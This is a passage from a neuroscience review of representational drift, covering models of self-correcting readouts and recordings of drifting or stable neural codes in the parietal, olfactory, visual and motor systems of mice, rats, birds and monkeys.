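For example, suppose ten inputs are active at the chosen place and each adds 1 unit to the downstream neuron's drive. Everywhere else, its drive is about 3. If two of the ten inputs shift to other places, the drive at the chosen place falls to 8, which is still the highest anywhere. Two other inputs that have started to fire there can then grow stronger until the drive is back at 10. After five such rounds, all ten original inputs might have been replaced. But if eight inputs had shifted before any correction, the drive at the chosen place would have been only 2. The neuron would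 then fire most somewhere else, and the same learning process would strengthen its response to the wrong place.

In the simulation, Rule and O'Leary replaced the tuning of the inputs one neuron at a time until the whole population had changed twice. With fixed weights, the downstream neuron gradually stopped responding. When it could only become more sensitive to all its inputs, its preferred place survived small changes but eventually jumped to a random new location. With the full mechanism, it kept its preferred place through both complete changes.

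This version still fails in the long run because the learning rule favors places where the inputs happen to vary most. The downstream neurons slowly come to respond to those places instead of their original ones. Making these neurons compete to stay active keeps their preferred places spread along the track, but they can still swap them.

The most durable versions add an internal model, a set of connections among the downstream neurons that stores how their activity normally fits together. If drift makes one neuron respond at the wrong place, its activity no longer fits the others', and the mismatch provides a second error signal. In simulations, these versions remained accurate while the inputs reorganized about ten times.

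They too can fail, for several reasons:

- **Too little practice.** The animal has to revisit the places, or its brain has to replay the activity, before much drift builds up.
- **Too much random change in the downstream synapses.** The simpler versions tolerated little of it. Those with an internal model tolerated daily random changes that accounted for about 8% of the variance in the weights, equivalent to a typical change of about 28% of their normal spread. That is roughly as large as the spontaneous changes in spines, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.
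- **A symmetrical environment.** On a circular track, the whole code can slowly rotate without creating any mismatch. A T-shaped maze does not have this problem.
- **Weak control of firing rates.** The neurons can then learn the internal model's mistakes and make them permanent.

With the internal model, the association between wall color and turn could survive the replacement of every parietal neuron that once encoded it, as the maintained-function view predicts. But Rule and O'Leary assumed that the connections in the internal model never change, so their most successful version still depends on a fixed part outside the changing code. They suggested that areas with more stable tuning, such as the motor cortex and the striatum, could supply this part. They did not explain how the brain would first learn the internal model's connections or later update them.

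These results come from a model, and its central assumption, that a shortfall in a neuron's variability controls how fast it learns, is a prediction for experiments to confirm. One feature was checked against the parietal recordings. About 30% of the variation in the recorded tuning seemed to be day-to-day fluctuation rather than lasting drift, and the simulated readouts tolerated that amount with only a modest loss of stability.

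### Sudden and gradual changes in tuning

Any readout that corrects itself from neural activity alone has to distinguish drift from noise. If a neuron fires slightly less than usual today, its tuning may have changed, or today's experience may have been slightly different. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, asked whether the size of individual changes affects how easily a readout can make this distinction.

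The study compared two simulated populations that drifted equally fast overall. In one, every neuron's preferred stimulus shifted a little each day. In the other, most neurons stayed the same while a few jumped to a new preference. An adaptive decoder received the true stimulus only on the first day. After that, it inferred changes in tuning from which neurons were active together. If two neurons that used to fire together no longer do, the tuning of at least one has probably changed.

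The decoder stayed accurate for longer when drift was sudden than when it was gradual. Small shifts are easy to mistake for noise, and mistakes carry over into later days because each day's estimate starts from the previous one. A sudden change in one neuron's tuning is easier to detect, and most of the other neurons remain a reliable reference for working out its new tuning. Larger populations helped with both kinds of drift, since doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare, but they helped more when drift was sudden.

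Micou and O'Leary then estimated how much of the drift in real data comes from sudden jumps. Their fit attributed about 74% of the change to jumps in the parietal recordings and 58% in recordings from the mouse visual cortex, where drift was slower. This matches their expectation that areas with faster drift need sudden changes more. But each estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.127). The tasks and recording schedules also differed between the two datasets.

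The finding that much parietal drift is sudden is better supported, but it does not show that the brain makes use of these jumps. They could arise simply because neurons have a firing threshold. A gradual change in synaptic strength would then have no visible effect until the input crossed the threshold, when the neuron would abruptly start or stop responding. The decoder is an idealized benchmark for how well any such mechanism could perform, not a proposal that neurons carry out its calculations.

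### Coordinated drift in four cortical areas

If several areas share information about the same task, drift in one creates a problem for the others unless they change with it. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons in the retrosplenial, visual, somatosensory and motor cortices of six mice. They recorded up to 14 sessions over 47 days. Each mouse walked around a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic arm that carried the microscope and moved in response to the forces the mouse applied.

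Activity patterns for the same places correlated at 0.47 between neighboring sessions but only 0.12 between the most distant ones. The decline fitted an exponential curve that tended toward zero, with no sign of a stable component. All four areas drifted at about the same rate, with a time constant of 9–10 sessions, or roughly a month.

Similar rates could arise in areas that drift independently, so the researchers examined departures from the average curve. When two sessions differed more than expected in one area, they tended to differ more than expected in the others too. These departures correlated at 0.66 on average, and the correlation was positive in every pair of areas in every mouse with enough data. The average correlation fell to 0.49 when the researchers removed the effects of measured behavior and excluded the first three sessions.

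The coordination could have other causes. One microscope recorded all four areas, so a session with poor focus or alignment could make the code seem to change everywhere at once. The researchers also moved the reward from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, which could have changed activity in all four areas. Controlling for movement and force would not necessarily remove either effect.

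The relations between places were much more stable than the neurons that encoded them. For each session, Peters and colleagues calculated how similar the activity was between every pair of 36 places. These similarities correlated at 0.97 between neighboring sessions and at 0.94 between the most distant ones. A rotation or reflection of the whole pattern of activity, which leaves all distances and angles unchanged, was enough to raise the average correlation between sessions from 0.33 to 0.98.

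As with place cells, a fixed readout can fail even when the relations between activity patterns are preserved. Suppose two neurons fire at rates (3, 1) in one place and (1, 3) in another, and a downstream neuron subtracts the second neuron's rate from the first's. Its output is 2 in the first place and −2 in the second. If the two neurons swap firing rates, the patterns are as far apart as before, but the outputs are reversed. The preserved relations do provide a reference for adjusting the downstream neuron's weights, and Rule and O'Leary's internal model depends on such a reference.

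The coordinated drift also fits the proposal that areas exchange error signals to stay consistent, but the experiment did not test for them. The areas tended to change by unusually large or small amounts at the same time, which a shared influence such as arousal could also produce. The experiment also did not show that the mice used the preserved information, because the robotic arm kept them on a set path and they received the reward automatically when they stopped in the right zone. Micou and O'Leary call for simultaneous recordings from a drifting population and the neurons that read it. If the readout adapts, its connections should change soon after the drift.

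## Odor and image codes in sensory cortex

The brain can correct a drifting code more easily if it has a stable one to compare it with. The sensory areas of the cortex seem a likely place to find a stable code, because an animal has to recognize the same smells and sights whenever it encounters them. Most early recordings from the visual, auditory and touch areas suggested that their codes were stable, but the code in the olfactory cortex turned out to be much less stable.

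### Thirty-two days of odors

Receptor cells in the nose send signals to the olfactory bulb, which passes them on to several areas, including the piriform cortex, or primary olfactory cortex. Each odor activates a different, scattered set of piriform neurons, and researchers had proposed that the brain identifies the odor from this set. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues tested whether an odor keeps activating the same set over time.

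The researchers cemented a thin electrode probe to each mouse's skull and followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days they presented four or eight odors, seven times each. The mice had no task to perform, and the odors had no particular meaning for them.

Responses measured within a single day shared 94% of their variation. This fell to 52% after 8 days, 31% after 16, 22% after 24, and 8% after 32. Only 2.8% of neurons kept stable responses to all the odors. Yet about the same share of neurons responded to an odor on each test day, and decoders fitted and tested on the same day lost little accuracy over the month.

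A decoder fitted on the first day performed close to chance by day 32. Some researchers think the first moments of a response are enough to identify an odor, so Schoonover and colleagues also fitted a decoder to the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 33%, where chance was 25%. Fitting a decoder to data from several earlier days did not improve its accuracy on a later day. The extra days should have helped if a stable core of neurons carried the odor's identity, but such a core could still exist among neurons the probe did not reach.

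Small movements of the probe are unlikely to explain the result. A typical neuron's electrical waveform on day 32 correlated at 0.97 with its waveform on day 0, compared with 0.31 for different neurons on the same day. Neurons seemed to move by a median of 3.5 micrometers relative to the probe, while the most similar neighboring neuron was typically 7.4 micrometers away, so the researchers may have mistaken a few neurons for their neighbors. But neurons with less stable waveforms did not show more drift. The best control was to present familiar and unfamiliar odors in the same sessions. The code for familiar odors drifted less than half as fast, and a moving probe should have affected both equally.

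### Daily exposure and foot shocks

To measure the rate of drift, Schoonover and colleagues represented the responses of all the recorded neurons to an odor as a vector, with one coordinate per neuron. An angle of 0 degrees between the vectors from two days means the same pattern of activity, and 90 degrees means unrelated patterns. After subtracting the variation within each day, the vector for an odor rotated by about 1.3 degrees a day. They then used further groups of five mice to test whether frequent exposure to an odor or associating it with danger slowed the drift.

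| Odor | Drift (degrees per day) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, still presented daily | 0.4 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Unfamiliar, same mice | 0.9 | 0.7–1.2 |
| Familiar, daily exposure stopped after 16 days | 1.0 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Unfamiliar, same mice | 1.0 | 0.7–1.2 |
| Paired with foot shock | 1.2 | 0.7–1.8 |
| Presented without shock in the same chamber | 0.9 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Neutral, same mice | 1.0 | 0.8–1.0 |

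Daily exposure more than halved the rate of drift while it continued, but sixteen days of it gave the code no detectable protection afterwards. This differs from the motor cortex, where a few of the spines that form during training last for months. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that the piriform cortex learns quickly and keeps overwriting what it has learned, like a scratch pad, and that any long-term record is stored elsewhere.

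Pairing an odor with shock had no detectable effect on drift. With five mice the estimate is imprecise, but the interval excludes a reduction as large as the one that daily exposure produced. The mice experienced the pairing only eight times, in one session. The experiment did not test an odor that matters to a mouse every day, such as the smell of its food, and responses to such an odor might drift differently.

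The shock experiment was also the only test of behavior toward the odors. The mice kept retreating into an artificial burrow when they smelled the shock-paired odor, but not the others, while the code for that odor drifted at the usual rate. So one learned response persisted through much of the change in the code. But the researchers did not test whether the mice could still recognize the neutral odors or tell them apart, and they did not silence the piriform cortex to find out whether the retreat depended on it. The olfactory bulb sends signals directly to other areas, such as the cortical amygdala, which could have triggered the retreat without the piriform cortex.

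### How repeated exposure could slow drift

Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024), in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, built a computer model of the bulb and piriform cortex to explain these results. *PNAS* published a version in 2025 as *Representational drift and learning-induced stabilization in the piriform cortex*. Between odor presentations, the strength *J* of each synapse in the model changes according to

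dJ/dt = ω(μ − J) + σJξ(t).

The first term pulls the strength back toward an average, μ, at a rate set by ω. The second adds random noise, ξ, scaled by σ and by the current strength, so strong synapses change more than weak ones, just as large spines change more than small ones. No connection in the model forms or disappears, yet changes in strength alone made the odor code drift by 1.3 degrees a day, which means that drift does not require spine turnover.

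While an odor is present, a second process changes each synapse according to the relative timing of spikes in the two neurons it connects. This pushes the synapses back toward a combination of strengths that produces the learned response to the odor. Many combinations can do this, and the process seldom restores the previous one exactly, so the code still drifts, but more slowly. In the model, responses to odors presented daily drifted at 0.58 degrees a day and responses to unfamiliar odors at 1.1, close to the measured rates. With eight days between presentations, the random changes had so long to build up that exposure barely slowed the drift.

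The model fits less well by another measure. After 32 days, its neurons' responses still shared 35% of their variation with the first day, compared with 8% in Schoonover and colleagues' recordings. It is still a concrete example of the maintained-function view, in which using a code repairs it and the repair has to be repeated. In the model, neurons that the bulb activated directly also drifted less than those recruited by other piriform neurons, a prediction that recordings could test.

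*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* contrasts the piriform cortex, where experience halved drift, with the hippocampus, where experience seems to destabilize the tuning of place cells. Morales and colleagues attribute the difference to timescale. They argue that over a few hours, learning itself changes the code, which researchers may count as drift, while over days or weeks, learning mostly cancels random change. This could explain Khatib's results, which covered only hours. It explains Geva and colleagues' results less well, because they found that experience altered spatial tuning over many days.

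### Whether the olfactory bulb is stable

The olfactory bulb might hold a lasting record of an odor if the piriform cortex does not. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found relatively stable responses in the bulb over six months, both in single neurons and in the population. Some drift must therefore arise within the piriform cortex, whose synapses are plastic enough to produce it. According to *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, these synapses undergo long-term potentiation much as CA1 synapses do.

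But the bulb also changes somewhat over time. *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed recordings from mice that smelled the same odors repeatedly over 7–9 days. Responses weakened and the population's code for the odors gradually rotated, but the relations between the codes for different odors stayed much the same. The piriform cortex may therefore inherit some of its drift from the bulb.

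In the piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues found that even the relations between odor codes changed. Two odors with similar codes one day might have dissimilar codes a few weeks later. A downstream area therefore could not use those relations to correct its readout, as Rule and O'Leary's internal model does. Morales and colleagues argue that the brain may have less need to preserve these relations for odors than for places. An animal can navigate only if neighboring places stay neighbors in the code, but an odor code can work as long as the odors remain distinguishable.

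Schoonover and colleagues attribute the instability to how the piriform cortex is wired. Axons from the olfactory bulb spread through it without apparent order, so when a neuron loses one input, the replacement may carry information about an unrelated odor. In the visual cortex, nearby axons carry signals from nearby parts of the scene, so a replacement is likely to resemble the lost input. On this account, the visual cortex should drift much less than the piriform cortex.

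### Gratings and movies

Two 2021 studies found that responses in the mouse visual cortex drift, by an amount that depends on what the mouse is watching. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, imaged the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Once a week for five to seven weeks, 12 mice watched gratings (moving stripes at 12 orientations) and a 30-second movie of natural scenes.

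Responses to the gratings barely changed. In 96% of the neurons tuned to orientation, the preferred orientation shifted by no more than one step in the sequence. Responses to the movie consisted of several peaks at different moments, and these peaks came and went over the weeks. The researchers measured the change with an index,

(W − B) / (W + B),

where W is how well a neuron's responses correlate within a session and B is how well they correlate between sessions. If W is 0.6 and B is also 0.6, the index is 0 and the neuron is stable. If B falls to 0.2, the index is 0.5. Dividing by the sum keeps a neuron with noisy responses from looking like one that drifts.

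About 20% of neurons responded to both the gratings and the movie, and even in these the index was higher for the movie. The same cell, with the same synapses, can therefore be stable for one stimulus and drift for another, which poor matching of cells between sessions cannot easily explain. The difference persisted when Marks and Goard cut the movie into short clips, ran the gratings together without pauses, or imaged through thinned bone instead of a glass window. They used thinned bone to guard against the surgical effects that had complicated the early spine studies. They could not identify why the difference was small or absent in three of the 12 mice.

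They suggest that existing connections explain the difference. Neurons that prefer the same orientation tend to be strongly connected, so when one responds to a grating, its neighbors do too, and their joint activity strengthens the connections that keep them alike. Neurons that happen to respond to the same moment of a movie probably have fewer connections with one another. In support of this, correlations between neurons changed more across weeks for the movie than for the gratings. However, the experiment did not map or alter any connections, so the changing correlations could be a result of the drift rather than its cause.

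### Firing rate, tuning and the relations between patterns

Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, analyzed public recordings from six visual areas. The data included nearly 60,000 neurons imaged over three sessions on different days and nearly 100,000 recorded with electrodes in single sessions. The researchers separated changes in a neuron's overall activity from changes in which moments of the movie it responded to. Marks and Goard's index combines the two.

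For natural movies, neurons' activity rates and tuning both changed within minutes and kept changing over days, although the change in tuning was modest. For gratings, activity rates changed over tens of minutes, but tuning stayed the same in most areas. In those areas, the code for gratings is therefore stable if it is defined by tuning but drifts if it is defined by activity rates. Rates also drifted while the screen was blank, which suggests that the neurons' excitability changed.

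Later visual areas do not seem to inherit a stable code from earlier ones. Deitch and colleagues found that the code in the primary visual cortex drifted faster than the code in the next area they compared it with. In the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, the code also drifted faster in the earlier of two regions.

The relations between activity patterns were much more stable. Two moments of the movie that evoked similar patterns on one day still did so days later, although individual neurons had changed. Deitch and colleagues showed this by pooling neurons from many mice into larger artificial populations, and the relations looked more stable as they included more neurons. Schoonover and colleagues tracked only about 60 neurons per mouse in the piriform cortex, so the relations between odors might also have looked more stable if they had recorded thousands.

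Neurons can also keep responding at the same points in a movie while the strength of their responses changes. Xia, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity*, found that each neuron in the primary visual cortex was active in a few brief episodes during the movie. The episodes occurred at the same points for weeks, but their size changed, and one episode could grow as another in the same neuron shrank. The researchers extracted a stable signal from the whole population.

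### Counting spikes and timing them

All these measures sum activity over fairly long periods. *‘Rhythm beats volume’*, a 2025 Rice University news release, describes an experiment that examined activity on a finer timescale. A team led by Chong Xie and Lan Luan implanted ultraflexible probes in the visual cortex of mice and tracked hundreds of neurons for 15 consecutive days. The mice saw nearly 12,000 images a day, including stripes, small patches and natural scenes.

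Many neurons that looked unreliable by the number of spikes they fired kept their preferences from day to day when the researchers measured spike timing to the millisecond. Decoders that used timing could identify what a mouse was seeing days after the researchers had fitted them, without any adjustment, and lost accuracy more slowly than decoders that used spike counts. Pairs of neurons also kept their timing relationships, with one tending to fire a certain interval after the other.

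A hypothetical neuron can support both conclusions. On the first day, it fires four spikes for image A, starting 40 milliseconds after the image appears, and two spikes for image B, starting at 120 milliseconds. Two weeks later, it fires two spikes for A and four for B, with the same start times. A readout that identifies A by a count of more than three spikes now gets both images wrong, while one that identifies A by an early first spike still gets both right.

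Whether this neuron's code has drifted depends on which readout the brain uses, and decoding alone cannot show which one that is. If the neurons receiving the spikes are sensitive to their timing, some apparent drift would not affect perception, and the brain would have less to correct. The result would also give some support to the fixed-parts view, because the same cells would still be signaling the same images. The result may not apply to smell. Schoonover and colleagues' electrodes were fast enough to record spike timing, but their analysis compared response sizes, and nobody knows whether piriform neurons would look more stable by the Rice team's measure.

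### Changes in where people look

A neuron's response also depends on what reaches the eye. Deitch and colleagues acknowledged that unrecorded behavior could affect their results, but reasoned that it would produce drift only if it changed gradually. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* shows that gaze does change gradually, at least in people. In this 2026 study, 14 adults looked freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks, with some photographs repeated in every session. The places people looked at in the same photograph were less similar when the sessions were further apart. Their gaze also became more concentrated.

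The researchers then darkened the less-viewed parts of each photograph and fed the results into an artificial neural network modeled on the primate visual system. The network's connections never changed, yet its activity at all four stages was less similar between sessions that were further apart. Even a brain with fixed parts could therefore show some drift.

The study does not establish how much of the drift in real brains comes from changes in gaze. It involved no brain recordings, and the time between sessions accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in gaze. Mice also have no fovea, the small central region of sharp vision that people point at whatever interests them. Marks and Goard report that eye movements did not explain their results, but according to the gaze study, they tracked only the average pupil position in each session. Gaze could help explain why responses to movies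 drift more than responses to gratings, because a screen full of stripes looks much the same wherever the eye points.

Bar-Ilan University's *Drifting representations in the visual cortex* notes that most evidence of drift comes from rodents. The gaze study cites one exception, Roth and Merriam's (2023) report that responses to natural images drift in human primary visual cortex. Changes in gaze are a particular concern in human studies because people look around a scene much more selectively than mice do.

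### Face cells in monkeys

Some cells in the monkey visual system respond mainly to faces, and they seem to be among the most stable neurons known. The Transmitter describes a 2014 study in which these cells kept the same responses for up to a year. Faces are complex natural images, so complexity alone cannot make a code drift. Marks and Goard's explanation could still hold if face cells are as closely connected to one another as neurons that share a preferred orientation, but this is a guess.

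Timothy O'Leary suggested to The Transmitter that monkeys may need steadier codes for faces than rodents do. This would fit the idea that codes for important stimuli drift less, but monkeys also see faces every day, and daily exposure slowed drift in the piriform cortex. Separating the effects of importance and exposure would require faces that matter to a monkey but that it rarely sees. The recording method may also have favored stable neurons. Marks and Goard warn that electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons, which may be steadier than the rest.

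## Learned and innate movements

Movements are easier to measure than perceptions because researchers can film a limb or record a song and check to within milliseconds whether the behavior has changed. Yet findings on motor skills conflict, and two teams that recorded from the same brain area in the same species reached opposite conclusions.

### One song, two sets of recordings

An adult male zebra finch sings a single courtship song, which he learns over roughly 100,000 repetitions and keeps for life. Its timing varies by less than 2% between renditions. The song depends on a premotor area called HVC. About half of HVC's excitatory projection neurons, which send signals to other areas, are silent during the song. The others each fire a burst of spikes at one or a few precise moments, and together the bursts form a sequence that spans the song.

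Liberti, Markowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Unstable neurons underlie a stable learned behavior*, imaged these neurons for five days with miniature microscopes on the heads of four birds. By the fifth day, 94 of 234 cells (40%) had significantly changed their average activity during the song. Most kept their timing but became more or less likely to fire, and some dropped out while others joined. Inhibitory neurons looked much steadier. In electrode recordings, six of them kept their firing patterns for weeks or months. The researchers propose that stable inhibition leaves gaps in which excitatory neurons can fire, so individual cells can join or drop out without altering the sequence.

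A later experiment suggests that the song can survive damage to the inhibitory neurons too. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of these neurons in adult birds. The song broke down for 30–90 days and then returned almost to its original form, although some features of HVC activity stayed abnormal. The researchers measured those features with the lights off rather than during singing, so it is unclear how much the singing sequence had changed.

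*Stable Sequential Activity Underlying the Maintenance of a Precisely Executed Skilled Behavior* (Katlowitz, Picardo and Long, 2018) used two-photon microscopy to follow 339 projection neurons in eight birds for 2 to 57 days, and found almost no change. Of the 333 neurons in the final analysis, 321 (96.4%) kept the same number of bursts over an average of 12 days, and four fell silent. The timing of a typical burst varied between days by 13 milliseconds, about 1.5% of the song's length. These deviations did not grow with time, so they look like fluctuations rather than drift.

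The recording method is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Liberti's microscopes collected light from cells far above and below the focal plane, and HVC neurons are small and often clumped together. A single bright spot can therefore combine light from several cells, and a slight shift of the microscope changes the mix. Two-photon microscopy largely avoids this problem. About two thirds of Liberti's cells were not visible on all five days, but disappearing cells cannot be the whole explanation, because 41 of the 77 cells that were visible every day (53%) had changed. The team also checked that unstable cells had not moved sideways more than stable ones, but light from a cell at a different depth could have entered the mix without any sideways movement.

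The analyses also differed. Katlowitz and colleagues assumed that a neuron's burst times are fixed within a session and estimated them from an average of six or seven renditions. With this method, a neuron that fired in every rendition one day and in half of them the next could count as unchanged. Liberti and colleagues compared average traces, which become fainter and noisier when a neuron fires less often. Both teams found that timing was mostly stable, so they disagree mainly about how reliably each neuron keeps firing across renditions.

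The role of cell type is harder to assess because neither team could tell the projection neurons that drive the motor pathway from those that send signals to the basal ganglia. The teams used different viruses to deliver the calcium indicator. Both viruses label both types of neuron, but each might have favored a different type. The difference Liberti's team found between steady inhibition and unsteady excitation may also be partly due to its methods, because it recorded inhibitory neurons with electrodes and excitatory ones mainly with a microscope.

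Katlowitz's birds sang to a female, whereas most of Liberti's sang alone, and finches sing more variably when alone. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe HVC as drifting more in solo practice than in performance. But one of Liberti's four birds also sang to a female, and even in the steadiest bird 32% of cells changed. Social context is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies' results.

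In Liberti's data, the neurons' activity changed mostly overnight, then moved slightly back toward the previous day's pattern during the day. A slipped microscope would not obviously move back, so some of the change may be real. The song also shifted very slightly overnight. But two-photon imaging is better evidence about single cells, and it suggests that most HVC neurons keep firing at the same point in the song for weeks, at least when the bird sings to a female.

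### Aligning recordings from different neurons

*Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2020) studied six monkeys for up to two years. The monkeys moved a handle from a central point to one of several surrounding targets while electrodes recorded about 100 neurons at a time in motor, premotor or somatosensory cortex. The set of recorded neurons kept changing. This can happen without any change in tuning, because electrodes shift slightly against the tissue (*Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*).

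The researchers reasoned that the activity of many neurons reflects a few shared patterns, called latent dynamics, which any large enough sample of neurons should reveal. To compare two days, they aligned the patterns in four steps:

1. They took equal numbers of reaches to each target from both days and put them in the same order. Each column in the two tables of firing rates then referred to the same moment of the same kind of reach.
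2. They used principal component analysis to reduce each day's firing rates to a few combined signals that captured most of the shared variation. For motor cortex they kept ten.
3. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted sum of the first day's signals and the weighted sum of the second day's signals that correlated most strongly. They then found the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the one before, and so on.
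4. They averaged the four highest correlations and divided by the same figure for two sets of trials from a single day. A result of 1 means that the two days match as well as two parts of one day.

In symbols, let L_A and L_B hold the combined signals from days A and B, with one row per signal and one column per moment. The method factors each table as Lᵀ = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and then computes

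Q_Aᵀ Q_B = U S Vᵀ.

The diagonal entries of S are the correlations. The weights are M_A = R_A⁻¹U for day A and M_B = R_B⁻¹V for day B. To use a day A decoder on day B, the researchers converted the day B signals to L_Bᵀ M_B M_A⁻¹.

In one monkey's motor cortex, the similarity of neural signals between days rose from 0.38 to 0.93 after alignment. Decoders of hand velocity worked almost as well on aligned signals from other days, up to two years later, as on signals from the day they were fitted. In an example from premotor cortex, a classifier identified which of eight targets was upcoming in 73% of trials on the day it was trained. On another day, it was correct in 54% of trials with alignment and 23% without. Guessing would be correct in 12.5%.

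None of this shows that single neurons drift, because alignment works equally well when the neurons are stable and the electrodes pick up different ones. Suppose two signals, u and v, control a reach. On the first day the electrodes pick up neuron A, which follows u, and neuron B, which follows v. On the second day they pick up neuron C, which follows u + v, and neuron D, which follows u − v. When u is 4 and v is 2, C and D read 6 and 2. Half their sum is 4 and half their difference is 2, so alignment recovers both signals, even though no neuron has changed. If the electrodes had instead stayed on A and B, and those two neurons had come to follow u + v and u − v, the readings would be the same and alignment would work just as well.

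Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, showed the problem with simulated networks of 250 units that produced five outputs. In one version the units kept their activity patterns, and in the other the patterns changed while the outputs stayed the same. After alignment, both versions looked equally stable. Alignment also works between animals, which share no neurons. *Neural Representational Consistency Emerges from Probabilistic Neural-Behavioral Representation Alignment* (2025) cites Safaie's team, who found closely matching patterns in different animals making the same reaches.

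Gallego and colleagues showed that the match is not just a product of the alignment method's flexibility. Alignment worked less well when they distorted the patterns nonlinearly, or when they replaced the real neurons with simulated ones that responded only to the movement. But they acknowledge that the method would also undo any linear change in the brain's code. Such changes are plausible, since a rotation was enough to match most of the drifting activity that Peters and colleagues recorded in mouse cortex.

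The same limit applies to brain-computer interfaces, which use decoders to let people control devices with their neural activity. In Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues' *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (2024), two people imagined reaching over 1,106 and 871 days, and alignment recovered stable patterns. Their individual neurons could still have changed as those in the mouse parietal cortex did, so the two findings are compatible. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review, uses "representational drift" for both changes in tuning and changes in which neurons the electrodes record. Both make a decoder fail, so an engineer can treat them alike, but only a change in tuning would be a problem for the brain.

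Gallego's method required information about which target the monkey was reaching for and when. *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026) also found that information about the task and behavior helped keep decoding stable. A brain that aligned its own drifting code this way would need similar information, much as the simulated parietal readout needed the mouse's true position.

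### The same neurons in rats for weeks

Jensen and colleagues avoided the need for alignment by following individual neurons. They trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own elaborate sequence of movements and then kept it. Electrodes recorded continuously from the motor cortex in three rats and, in the other three, from the dorsolateral striatum, which receives input from the motor cortex. The rats lived and performed the task in automated cages, which kept conditions constant, and cameras tracked their forelimbs.

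The researchers averaged each neuron's firing at each moment of the movement, then correlated these profiles between days. The correlations stayed high for the 49 neurons they recorded for at least two weeks. Correlations between different neurons were near zero, so the high correlations did not arise because the task made all neurons fire alike. Gallego's alignment did not make the activity look more stable, as expected if the neurons had not changed.

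To estimate how fast the remaining similarity declined, the researchers fitted

ρ = βe^(−δt/τ),

where ρ is the correlation between two days, β is its starting level, δt is the number of days between them and τ is the time over which the correlation falls to 37% of its starting level.

| Measure | Striatum | Motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| τ for lever pressing, median neuron | 87 days | 29 days |
| τ for lever pressing, extrapolated to long recordings | 103 days | 75 days |
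| τ for an innate shaking movement, median neuron | 102 days | 75 days |
| Correlation between neural and movement changes, lever pressing | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The same, simulated with a fixed link between movement and firing | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The extrapolation corrects for temporary fluctuations, such as changes in thirst or hormones. If similarity drops during the first two days and then levels off, drift looks rapid in a two-day recording, while a two-week recording shows the plateau. Shortening the data from the neurons with the longest recordings also made drift look faster, so the correction does not merely reflect which neurons the electrodes could hold for longest. The correction matters a great deal in the motor cortex, where the uncorrected time constant of 29 days is close to the roughly one month that Peters and colleagues found in mouse cortex. Even a τ of 75 days means stability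 over weeks. If the decline continued at that rate, 67% of the similarity would remain after a month but less than 1% after a year.

The rats' movements also changed slowly, in ways that did not affect their success. To test whether this explained the neural drift, the researchers compared changes in movement and neural activity between consecutive days. A neuron's activity tended to change more when the forelimb movements changed more. The correlations averaged 0.30 and 0.25, well above those found after shuffling the days of the movement data.

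The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much drift changes in movement alone would produce. For each neuron, they fitted a model to one day's data. The model converts a weighted sum of movement measurements into an expected firing rate and generates random spikes at that rate. They kept the weights fixed and fed in the movements from every day, so any drift in the simulated activity had to come from the movements. The simulated correlations were close to the real ones, so changes in movement could account for much of the observed drift.

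The match does not show that changes in movement account for all of the drift. In the striatum, the real correlation was somewhat lower than the simulated one, so some drift may be unrelated to movement. It is also unclear whether the changes in movement caused the drift or resulted from it. In a constant environment, a lasting change in how a rat moves must come from a change in its nervous system. The circuit may therefore have drifted in ways that altered the movement but not the reward. In that case, whether the rat's behavior stayed the same depends on whether one measures its success or the path of its paw.

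The innate movement was the wet-dog shake, a rapid twisting of the whole body that rats perform about 50 times a day. An accelerometer on the head detected each shake. Activity during shakes was about as stable as during lever pressing, although other circuits generate the shake. Rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task but not to perform it, so its steady activity may not be what preserves the skill. That activity may partly reflect sensory feedback or signals from other motor areas. The striatum is a better candidate for storing the skill, because rats need it to perform the task.

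### Mixed results in mice and monkeys

Recordings from mouse motor cortex published in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether neurons' activity stays stable. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* followed neurons for more than a month after mice had mastered a reaching task and describes their activity as remarkably stable. The mean squared difference between a neuron's responses in different sessions was 0.02, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shifted the trials in time. The responses were therefore far more alike than expected by chance, but they may still have changed. The researchers also used this similarity to check that they had followed the same cells, which can make neurons look more stable than they are.

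*Emergence of Task-Related Motor Cortical Dysfunction in Mice with Progressive Parkinsonism* reports much less stability in its healthy control mice. The researchers sorted neurons that project to the spinal cord by whether their activity rose or fell during movement. Between 14 and 20 weeks of age, only 4% of the neurons whose activity rose, and 10% of those whose activity fell, stayed in their category at three or more ages. This sorting can exaggerate change, because a neuron near the cutoff may switch category after a small shift in activity. The researchers also used miniature microscopes, which may blend signals from different cells, as Liberti's did.

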